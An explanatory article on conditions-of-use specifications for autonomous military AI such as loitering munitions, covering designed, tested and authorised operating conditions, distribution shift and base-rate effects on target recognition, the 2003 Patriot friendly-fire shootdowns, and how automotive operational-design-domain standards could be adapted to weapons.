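# Conditions of use for military AI: limiting autonomous systems to the environments they were designed for

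## What a conditions-of-use specification is

A conditions-of-use specification is a written statement of where, when, against what and for how long a military AI system may operate. It also covers how users check that those conditions hold and what happens when they no longer do. Such a specification could apply to any military software that learned its task from data, but it matters most for weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. No state appears to have published a complete one. Its elements come from weapons law, defence policy, safety engineering and machine learning.

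Take a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose its camera feeds software that recognises armoured vehicles, and a brigade wants to send it against a supply convoy on a country road. The people who launch it have to assume that:

- the ground is open enough for the camera to see whole vehicles, without tree cover or camouflage netting over them;
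- the cloud stays above the height at which the munition flies, and the wind stays within what its small airframe can handle;
- few civilians are near the road, and nothing they drive looks like an armoured vehicle from above (a combine harvester might);
- the enemy does not jam the satellite signals that keep the munition inside its search area, or replace them with false ones, and the radio link to the operator survives if anyone means to call off the attack;
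- all of this remains true until the strike, which may come an hour after launch.

Jamming, false signals and poor visibility are common concerns. *Ukraine War Highlights New Role for Loitering Munitions* (2025), by the market-analysis firm Forecast International, lists them among the weaknesses of loitering munitions.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of fictional cases from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes almost exactly this attack. The convoy has two armoured escorts, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which, nobody knows which, carries specialised munitions or air defence parts. It moves in low light through farmland with villages and canals, where some civilians still drive despite advice to evacuate. The attackers want to strike at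 a canal bridge before the convoy reaches a more populated stretch, and cloud is forecast to degrade their sensors within the hour. The compendium then varies the facts. In the adverse versions, civilian cars mix with the convoy and electronic interference produces duplicate tracks. In the uncertain versions, traffic fluctuates unpredictably and the source of the interference is unknown. Using the same munition with the same software could be reasonable in one version and reckless in another.

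### The weapon, its software and its people

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the wording of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons. The directive contrasts them with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator assigns it to one identified column, and autonomous if the operator sets it to attack any armoured vehicle within a given area.

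The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made a similar distinction in September 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, which is not an official record, the chair said that a system that selects its own targets within a class still falls under the group's working description. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage, while the UN description depends on what a system is *capable of* doing. This difference would matter for a munition with an autonomous mode that its owners never mean to use.

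Weapons that home on radar emissions can already be fully autonomous, according to the Israeli security research institute INSS (2025), whereas camera-guided ones need an operator to select the target. Machine-learned target recognition would remove that need. The developer collects images, and people label the ones that show armoured vehicles. These labelled images are the training data. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels, without anyone writing down what an armoured vehicle looks like. The test data are other labelled images, or live trials, that the developer keeps out of training and testers use to count the network's mistakes.

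That count estimates how well the network will do on similar scenes. It is a much weaker guide to different scenes, and a change in the surroundings can matter even if the network's error rates stay the same. Suppose the network flags 95% of the armoured vehicles in view and wrongly flags 1% of the lorries. On a road with 2 armoured vehicles and 20 lorries, it would produce on average 1.9 correct flags and 0.2 false ones. With 200 lorries on the road, the same software would produce on average 2 false flags, and any given flag would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

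Several people share the job of keeping an autonomous system within the environments it was designed for. The developer builds the system, and the tester measures how it performs. An approving authority decides whether the armed forces may have it and for which uses. A commander then chooses to use it in a particular operation, and an operator launches it and supervises it if there is a working link. One office can hold more than one of these roles, but the knowledge is still divided. The developer knows which images the system was trained on but has never seen the valley where the munition will fly, while the commander usually knows the valley but not the training images.

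### The law that the users have to apply

Three rules of the law of armed conflict come up repeatedly in this subject. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets them out as duties of the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Distinction allows them to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that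 the harm would be disproportionate.

The user of an autonomous weapon makes these judgements at launch, without knowing which object the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when. Lawyers disagree about when the "attack" begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the weapon's target profile is in danger. On their view, the lawfulness of the attack depends on the user's assumptions staying valid after launch. The user can rely on this more easily for objects that are military by nature, such as warships, than for a bridge, whose status depends on how people use it. Armoured vehicles mostly belong with the easier cases, but some armies build ambulances on the hulls of personnel carriers.

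### The four parts

A specification states those assumptions so that people can check and act on them. For the munition, it might contain the following, though the figures here are invented.

1. Permitted conditions. The munition may attack turreted armoured vehicles on open farmland, inside a box of four kilometres by six, with cloud above 600 metres, satellite navigation working and no civilian traffic within 300 metres of the target, for at most 40 minutes after launch.
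2. Checks. A weather report covers the cloud, and a surveillance drone's feed, no more than ten minutes old, covers the traffic. The munition's own receiver measures the quality of the satellite signal throughout the flight.
3. A stopping rule. If any check fails, or if its result does not arrive, the munition carries out its fallback, the pre-set action for that case. Here it breaks off and flies to an empty field to disarm.
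4. A revision rule. A named authority may change the first three parts, and only on stated evidence. New recognition software, or an enemy who starts welding cages onto his tanks, sends the munition back to the testers.

Much of this is familiar practice. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that people could restrict where, when and for how long every existing autonomous weapon operated, and what types of target it could attack. Some of those weapons also deactivated or destroyed themselves in situations beyond their programming. The American directive calls for weapons that complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints their commanders intend, and that otherwise end it or get further input from the operator before continuing. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, it also requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and how the weapon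 is used.

A specification adds the connection between the parts. A cloud limit protects the people on the road only if somebody measures the cloud and the measurement can stop the munition. The fourth part is easy to leave out, and leaving it out would probably do damage slowly, as units found the limits out of date and got used to ignoring them.

### Designed, tested and authorised conditions

The first part of the specification raises the question of who decides which conditions are permitted. People often confuse three different sets of conditions.

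The designed conditions, $D$, are the environments and uses for which the developer built the system. Engineers of automated vehicles have a similar notion, the operational design domain. The tested conditions, $T$, are those in which somebody has measured its performance. The authorised conditions, $A$, are those in which the state permits it to operate. The American directive points to all three when it tells senior commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their "design, testing, certification", training and approval. It does not express this as a rule about sets, but the idea goes into one easily:

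$$A \subseteq D \cap T$$

In words, the state authorises only conditions that lie within both the design and the tests. A second rule governs the operation itself. Let $c(t)$ stand for the actual conditions at time $t$, a list of values for terrain, cloud, traffic, jamming, target type and whatever else the specification covers. Then

$$c(t) \in A \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from activation until the strike or deactivation.}$$

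Suppose the developer built the munition for open country by day and by night, and the testers flew it only by day, including once over a town to see how it would fail. Night is in $D$ but not in $T$, so nobody has measured how the munition performs then. The town is in $T$ but not in $D$, and one good result there may be luck, because nobody engineered the system for towns. Only open country by day is in both. The approving authority would normally narrow this further, first by removing any tested conditions in which the munition did badly, and then for non-engineering reasons, such as a refugee route across the plain.

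A conditions-of-use specification covers how a system is used as well as where. The most valuable target in the fictional convoy is a commercial vehicle, but the munition recognises armoured ones. If a commander had the software adjusted to accept lorries, that use would fall outside $D$ and $T$ even on the same road in perfect weather.

The boundaries are less sharp than they look in the notation, because testers sample a limited number of points and conditions interact. Forty flights in haze and forty under jamming do not show how the system performs in haze *and* jamming, when the image is blurred and the position is uncertain. Somebody has to judge how far each result generalizes. Nobody observes $c(t)$ directly, either. People infer it from reports and sensor readings, some of them late, and in the uncertain versions of the convoy case nobody can establish whether the conditions lie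 inside $A$. It is safer to read the rule as treating "cannot tell" as "outside", though some targets will then be missed.

### How it differs from neighbouring documents

Armed forces already have documents that restrict weapons, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether they need another.

Rules of engagement, a state's orders to its own forces about when and against whom they may use force, are the closest thing to a conditions-of-use specification. For the munition, they might allow attacks on enemy armour west of the canal once two independent sources have confirmed the target, but they would not normally record whether anyone had tested the recognition software on vehicles under netting. Some of their content does overlap with a specification. In the fictional war that Persi Paoli and colleagues describe, each side's rules and guidance on force set thresholds for autonomous engagement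 and give instructions for aborting under electronic interference, both of which belong in a specification. Commanders and governments can loosen rules of engagement when the campaign requires it, but they cannot loosen $D \cap T$ by order, because it depends on what engineers built and testers measured. Under the rule above, rules of engagement can therefore narrow the authorised conditions but never extend them beyond $D \cap T$.

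A technical manual, by contrast, would give the munition's launch procedure, battery life and maximum wind speed, and so would specify a good part of $D$. But it would not cover civilians or who may authorise the flight, so a crew could follow it exactly and still launch over a road full of refugees.

A weapon review is a state's legal assessment of whether using a weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might conclude that the munition is lawful against armour in open country and unlawful in towns, and that finding belongs in the first part of the specification. But reviewers finish their work before the munition flies, so they can't respond when the cloud comes down. Their conclusion covers what the munition should do then only if they attach conditions about cloud.

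The specification's relation to human control is harder to define because people use "human control" to mean different things. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that many take it to mean direct operation of the weapon, while "judgement" covers the wider range of decisions from design to use. In the narrow sense, human control would require an operator to watch the munition's video and approve or veto each dive. That requirement leaves out what the operator needs to know to do this well, for instance that the haze on the screen is thicker than anything in the tests. In the wider sense, the specification is a form of human control. Boulanin and colleagues count limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration as one kind of control, limits on its environment as a second, and supervision as a third.

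Some people who demand human control object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, and no conditions-of-use specification can meet that objection. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a strict version of it would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, at least where they endanger people or their property. Someone who holds that view would object to an autonomous munition hitting an armoured vehicle and its crew, even if the munition was inside its authorised conditions.

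## The case for tying deployment to the design environment

Someone who accepts autonomous weapons in principle may still ask why a commander should keep them inside the conditions that engineers designed for and testers measured. The limits have a cost, because the commander gives up every target that lies outside them. One can put the case for paying that cost in four steps:

1. People know how a system performs only in the conditions in which they have tested it.
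2. In other conditions it can fail badly, and in ways that are hard to foresee.
3. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to anticipate the effects of an attack and to limit them.
4. Therefore armed forces should use the system only in conditions in which they know how it performs.

Step 1 is too strong. Some public evidence supports step 2, but not much. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that whatever the commander does instead will be no worse.

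### What a test result covers

Step 1 is false of many ordinary weapons. An artillery crew can rely on a firing table for a distance at which nobody fired a test round, because the physics of a falling shell connects that distance to the ones people tested. No comparable theory predicts a neural network's performance in haze from its performance in clear air. The recognition software in the convoy example learned whatever features separated armoured vehicles from everything else in its training images. Some of these probably belong to the vehicle, such as the turret, but others may belong to the setting, such as the hard shadow that a tall hull throws at noon. That shadow disappears under cloud, and nobody can easily tell beforehand how much the network depended on it.

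In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. If $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label, the training and test data follow one joint probability distribution, $p(x,y)$, and the battlefield data follow another, $q(x,y)$, which can differ from $p(x,y)$ in several ways.

- In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same: $q(x) \neq p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Snow causes this, and so does a new camera or a steeper viewing angle.
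- In label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks as it did before: $q(y) \neq p(y)$ while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. Adding 180 lorries to the road in the earlier example was a label shift.
- In concept shift, the same image calls for a different label, even if the image was never ambiguous. An armoured personnel carrier may look the same on the day the enemy starts to use it as an ambulance, but attackers may no longer strike it.

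An enemy can cause any of these on purpose, by draping nets over its tanks, driving them among refugees or moving shells in bread vans. Some tricks cost almost nothing. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* mentions an experiment in which an object recogniser classified an apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

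A little arithmetic shows how much a test leaves open. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the scenes on an operation are of a kind that testers never sampled, while the rest resemble the tests. The overall error rate is then

$$e_{\text{use}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,e_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon\,e_{\text{new}}.$$

If the network made errors in 5% of the test scenes and 30% of the operation takes place in untested haze, the first term is 3.5%. The error rate in haze, $e_{\text{new}}$, could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate is between 3.5% and 33.5%. Narrowing that range requires test flights in haze, because more flights in clear weather would make the 5% more precise but leave the range about as wide.

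So a better version of step 1 is that tests establish performance for the kinds of scene they sampled, and that for other scenes people depend on engineering judgement, which is a poor guide to how learned recognisers will perform. Including those other scenes in the training data doesn't fill the gap. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers trained it on many landscapes but checked it only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical images, because the developers kept adjusting it until it did well in the one setting they were checking. Overfitting of this sort is a familiar problem in machine learning. In the notation of the previous section, the tropics would be in $D$ but not in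 $T$.

### One recogniser on two roads

In the lorry example, label shift made a flag about as likely to be wrong as right. It can make flags much less reliable than that, again without any change in the network's error rates. For example, a recogniser might have a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of military vehicles, and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. Suppose it is used on 10,000 vehicles near a front line, where half are military, and then on 10,000 on a road behind the front, where one in a hundred is.

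| | Half are military | One in a hundred is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 5,000 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct detections | 4,750 | 95 |
| False detections | 100 | 198 |
| Share of detections that are correct | 98% | 32% |

The environment changed and the model did not. In general, if $\pi$ is the military share of the traffic, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of detections that are correct is

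$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With these error rates, the share of flagged vehicles that are actually military falls below one half once fewer than about 2% of all vehicles are military. Overall accuracy, a common summary statistic that measures the share of all vehicles classified correctly, would hide this problem. It rises from 96.5% on the first road to 98% on the second, because most of the traffic there is civilian and the recogniser classifies nearly all of it correctly.

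Better software could bring the second road back to 98% correct detections at the same sensitivity, but only if the false-positive rate fell from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 5,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to show the recogniser roughly 15,000 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Keeping the munition off the second road is far easier. One reason to limit civilian traffic, as the invented specification does, is to keep up the military share of what the camera sees. The limit also keeps people away from the explosion.

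### Evidence from tests and from use

The study most often associated with step 2 is Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He argues that an autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used. In war, weather, damage, clutter and deliberate deception interfere with all of these conditions. Some failures are therefore certain, although nobody can predict what they will be. In UNIDIR's press release (2021), he calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" and says this sets the systems apart from other complex weapons.

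Popular Science illustrates why it matters whether testing reveals an error. Soldiers can watch for a known error, such as a camera mistaking trees for people. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people in a way that testing never revealed, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the detection until after the shooting.

Holland Michel's argument explains why performance should drop outside the tested conditions, but measurements are needed to show by how much, and armed forces publish few. The best-known figure comes from a U.S. Air Force trial that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the service, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, developers first gave an experimental target-recognition program the output of a sensor that viewed the scene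 at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. They then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence scores indicated 90%.

This is a general's anecdote, with no sample size and no accuracy figure for the original conditions, in which he said only that the program did well. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change caused the errors. The program was also experimental, and it is now five years old. But the gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence matters for any specification, because it means that a system's confidence may stay high when conditions leave the tested range. A rule that lets the munition strike whenever its software reports 90% confidence would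 not have helped here.

This failure may have been foreseeable. Simpson introduced the result with "What a surprise", apparently in irony, and blamed the wrong training data. Anyone who knew that the program had learned from oblique views could have predicted trouble with vertical ones, though perhaps not a fall to 25%. If the developers had provided a written statement of the conditions they designed for, whoever chose the second sensor would have had that information.

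The Maven Smart System is the American military's main software for finding and ranking targets in satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. A 2026 article in Air Force Times puts its accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and at less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe older models than those now in use, and the article does not explain how accuracy was measured. Still, they suggest that weather alone can halve the accuracy of a system the military had already fielded.

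In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. His figure is a manufacturer's estimate unsupported by a trial, but his account shows a user already tying autonomy to conditions for practical reasons.

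### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of a weapon that did not fit its surroundings predates modern machine learning. The American air-defence system Patriot uses radar to track objects in the air, software to classify them by rules that programmers wrote, and missiles to destroy those classified as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews killed three airmen when they shot down a British Tornado, which the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars), and an American F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile.

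The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The crew sent a signal to the aircraft's identification-friend-or-foe transponder, which answers such signals from its own side with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. This account comes from *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the board of inquiry's findings.

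The board concluded that the threat-classification settings were much too broad for the Iraqi theatre. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, but the board thought they should have been based on the known Iraqi threat. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria. The crew's training also concentrated on generic threats and neglected both Iraqi ones and false alarms.

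The settings were only one of eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded one set of identification codes, and the planners of the return route had not considered where the Patriots were. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown even with the broad settings. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation emphasised the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That finding clears the crew, but it also means that following the procedures did not prevent the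 shootdown.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed both shootdowns and Patriot's wider record. It judged the system's operating philosophy, displays and software "a poor match to the conditions" of the war. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software, which they would need to do under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

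These figures are a real example of the base-rate problem. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, roughly one in 20,000, although many sorties never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American units carried out only 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. If there had been hundreds of incoming missiles, the same error rate per sortie would have made friendly aircraft a far smaller share of the engagements.

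Hawley, a U.S. Army researcher who examined the human side of the incidents, also provides the best evidence that such failures are foreseeable. A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers' upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the operators' training and procedures did not account for it. Patriot's role had also gradually changed. The Army built it to shoot down aircraft, but after the 1991 Gulf War used it mainly against ballistic missiles. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that twelve years of training for that task had eroded the officers' skill at following all other air traffic.

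So the Patriot case supports the proposal for a different reason than Holland Michel's. Testers had found the weakness, but the operators didn't know about it, and a conditions-of-use specification is meant to pass such findings on to them. It is harder to say what the specification should have contained. The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that with the Iraqi air force grounded there was never any reason to fire at an aeroplane. But a ban on firing at aircraft would not have helped by itself, because the software had labelled both aircraft as missiles. A rule that a poorly connected battery must get confirmation from headquarters before firing on an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, at some risk to the battery's crew if the missile had been real, but it would not have covered the F/A-18.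 A rule that switched Patriot off in crowded airspace would have left troops exposed to the nine ballistic missiles, all of which Patriot engaged and none of which did any damage.

### How much the law adds

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution support step 3, since people can't weigh expected civilian harm if they don't know what the weapon will hit. Popular Science points out that trusting a machine does not release soldiers from these duties. In the same article, Holland Michel asks how anyone could enforce accountability for a weapon whose failure points no existing test would have revealed.

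But the law requires feasible precautions and a reasonable judgement on the information available, not a measured error rate, and commanders have always made such judgements with poor information. They can also limit the effects of an attack without knowing how well the recogniser works. If a munition searches for armoured vehicles over empty desert, and the commander has good grounds to believe that no civilians are within its reach, it will hit only rocks, wrecks or the wrong enemy vehicle even if its recogniser fails completely. The legal argument for staying within the tested conditions is therefore much weaker where there are no civilians nearby. An approving authority could reasonably accept less test evidence for the desert than for farmland with villages.

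Armed forces also have reasons besides law to accept the limits. The Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew, and armed forces would want to prevent such losses even if there were no law of armed conflict.

The argument applies more strongly to some systems than to others. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain that critics of military AI often attribute a fault of one type of system to all the others. They also hold that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself, which is close to the idea behind a conditions-of-use specification. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that older radar-homing munitions such as the Israeli Harpy behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. Engineers can extrapolate from tests of such a weapon with more confidence than from tests of one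 that recognises vehicles by camera. That confidence should have limits, because Patriot's rules were explicit and still did not suit the war.

### People fail too

A sceptic can reply that soldiers and ordinary weapons also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody writes a special document for them. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two U.S. Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* describes an investigation that found many human and technical failures, after which the Air Force took the two pilots off flying duty for three years.

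In a more recent and much worse case, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, until a wall separated the two some time between 2013 and 2016. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had picked the target. According to Air Force Times, former military officials blamed people who had fed the system outdated data, which would mean the missile went where people sent it. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared.

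The objection is right that limits are needed even without autonomy. If the reports about Minab are correct, a maximum age for target data, with a fresh check of what stands at the coordinates, might have prevented the strike. Armed forces also restrict people to the conditions they have trained for. For example, a pilot who has not qualified to fly on instruments is not supposed to fly into cloud.

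Still, there are reasons to be stricter with learned software. A hundred munitions with the same network will tend to make the same mistake in the same haze, possibly within minutes of each other, whereas a hundred soldiers in an unfamiliar valley will make different mistakes, and some of them will notice that something is odd and ask. Soldiers can also say that they are unsure, while the program in Simpson's trial was wrong three times out of four with high confidence. This contrast has limits, since the Patriot crew had been taught to react quickly and trust the system, and they did. The Maven figures do not settle the question either, because they include 84% for human analysts but no figure for analysts in bad weather, and analysts presumably also find fewer vehicles in a snowstorm.

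Narrow use also makes it easier for people to catch a machine's errors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, who oversees the U.S. Air Force's battle-network programmes, argues that if the Air Force restricts AI to narrow tasks, operators still have a good sense of what the results should look like and can second-guess the software. Without that sense, a supervisor would struggle to spot an error.

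### No war matches the test range

Holland Michel's premise poses a problem for the conclusion. If battlefield data always vary more than development data, no operation takes place in exactly the tested conditions. Read literally, the rule $A \subseteq D \cap T$ would authorise nothing, and commanders would soon ignore it.

Conditions have to match only in the respects that affect performance, and only to within some tolerance. The colour of the barns may not matter to a munition that recognises vehicles, and testers find out by changing one condition at a time, then several together. With enough of these experiments, $T$ becomes a region whose boundaries testers have looked for. The Air Force trial was least useful for this purpose because three conditions changed and it produced only one result, so it could not separate their effects.

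That reply works only for variables that someone has thought of. If nobody knows that hot radiators confuse the sensor, nobody will write a limit on them, and a munition can fail while inside every stated limit. But limits on area, duration and the number of strikes cap the damage whatever the cause, so they guard against unknown weaknesses as well as the known ones that limits on cloud, terrain and target type address. People who are most worried about unforeseeable failures should therefore care more about restricting the area and flight time than about adding weather conditions to the specification.

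### The less discriminate alternative

The hardest objection to answer is that the commander's other options may be more dangerous to civilians. Suppose the limit bars the use of a loitering munition in haze, a convoy is about to reach a town, and the only other weapon in range is unguided artillery. Following the limit could then lead to more civilian deaths than breaching it would.

Suppose, for illustration, that the artillery would kill 4 civilians on average, and that the munition would kill 1 if its recogniser works in haze as it did in the tests and 10 if it fails. If the probability of failure is $p$, the munition's expected toll is $1 + 9p$, which is lower than the artillery's when $p$ is below one third. A commander who is confident that $p$ is about 5% has a strong humanitarian reason to use the munition. The disagreement is about $p$, which nobody has measured in haze. Claims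 that the munition is the more discriminate weapon usually rest on tests in clear air. The artillery's inaccuracy, by contrast, is well known, so planners can account for it when they judge proportionality, and may decide that the attack is unlawful.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. An untested weapon may be better than a tested but crude one, and attackers must compare the two to meet their duty to choose means of attack that keep civilian harm low. A limit that forbade the comparison would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

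The commander often has more options than the example suggests. He can wait, attack somewhere else or let the convoy go. He may also be able to use the munition without its autonomy, by having an operator pick the individual vehicle, as Matviyuk's company does. Jamming can remove that option, and defenders under missile attack can't wait. For such emergencies, it seems better to decide in advance who may authorise an exception and on what evidence than to leave the decision to a crew with a minute to make it. Some national rules do this through waivers for urgent military need.

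## Writing down the permitted conditions

A crew with a minute to decide can use only limits that are already written down in terms the crew can check. Engineers of automated cars have the most practice at writing such limits. They use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. Their standards for describing these conditions are the obvious place to start, although they were not written with an enemy in mind.

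### What the driving standards offer

The American engineering society SAE formally defines the operational design domain in SAE J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels. ASAM, an association of carmakers and suppliers that develops data formats for vehicle testing, quotes the 2021 edition's definition: the operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and requirements that certain traffic or road features be present or absent.

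People use the term "operational design domain" more loosely than that. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, list six definitions from the engineering literature. One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, while another covers only where the vehicle can operate safely. Putting "safely" in the definition confuses the designed conditions with the tested ones. Here the term means only the designed conditions, the set $D$.

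In 2020 the British standards body BSI published PAS 1883, a vocabulary for describing the conditions that define these domains. It informed the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). According to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), PAS 1883 has since become guidance on how to apply ISO 34503.

ISO sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and anything else fixed in place), environment (weather, light, radio links) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Writers must give an objective measurement for each condition. For instance, a system that copes only with light rain needs a domain that specifies light rain, defined as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Writers can also link conditions, so that a vehicle's top speed is 70 km/h on a dry road and 40 km/h in rain, or add a time limit, such as two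 minutes of heavy rain.

Two more of the standard's terms apply to weapons. The target operational domain is the place where somebody wants to use the system, which for the munition is the farmland around the canal. The current operational domain is whatever surrounds the system at a given moment, written $c(t)$ earlier. ISO defines no term for the conditions an authority permits, so $A$ has to come from defence policy.

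Under the standard, a general term includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy, so a domain that permits "rain" also permits a cloudburst. Anyone applying this rule to weapons could permit more than they intended, because "armoured vehicles" would include an ambulance built on the hull of a personnel carrier.

ISO also leaves out test procedures and monitoring requirements, and BSI lists the same exclusions for PAS 1883. The standards therefore help people state a limit clearly, but the evidence for the limit and the means of checking it must come from elsewhere.

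### What war adds

Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, reviewed the vocabularies used to describe driving conditions because they needed one for a drone. They found little on rugged terrain or dense forest, and nothing adequate on classes of airspace, weather that changes with altitude or collisions with birds. Their own vocabulary for land and air systems fills these gaps and grades environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). A grade is easy to include in a military order, but a single letter doesn't show which condition is difficult, and a munition that can handle grade C wind may fail in grade C light.

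Al-Shareefy and colleagues also include man-made interference, which they define as unwanted signals or disruptions. Jamming fits that definition, but a jammer differs from a faulty power line because the enemy switches it on when the attack begins. A month of clear satellite reception over the canal is therefore poor evidence that reception will be clear during the strike.

The division that Boulanin and colleagues propose is more useful for military conditions, because it sorts them by what people can do about them.

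Controls on a weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, tasks and effects, and the time and area in which it operates. They also include ways to deactivate it. Most of these are settings that a commander can choose before launch. The time limit matters because a commander's knowledge becomes outdated. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the U.S. Navy, treats a mission's duration and extent as a separate category of risk because a mission that is long or covers a wide area can invalidate the assessment made beforehand. For example, if civilian vehicles turn onto a road at random, one an hour on average, the chance that none arrives is 85% over ten minutes but 51% over forty.

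Controls on the environment mean either using the weapon only where there are no civilians or keeping them out during the operation. A navy can sometimes keep them out with a warning zone at sea, but a brigade can't close a road behind enemy lines, so it has to watch the road and wait until no civilians are on it. The brigade also has to choose its weather and terrain, and it may have to accept some jamming and poor satellite navigation because the enemy decides when they occur.

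Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene, but they usually depend on a radio link. The enemy can jam that link along with the satellite signals the munition uses to stay inside its permitted area. If the written conditions rely on the operator to stop a munition that has lost its position, jamming can therefore disable both safeguards at once.

Enemy deception doesn't fit neatly under any of the three headings. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, point out that automated recognition may lead people to change how they look and behave, and ask whether the software can withstand disguise, camouflage and decoys. They want developers to keep a record for each autonomous capability within a weapon, listing its intended uses, known risks and the outside networks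 or inputs it depends on. The munition would have separate entries for navigation and recognition, which is sensible because a jammer defeats navigation, while a painted tarpaulin defeats recognition.

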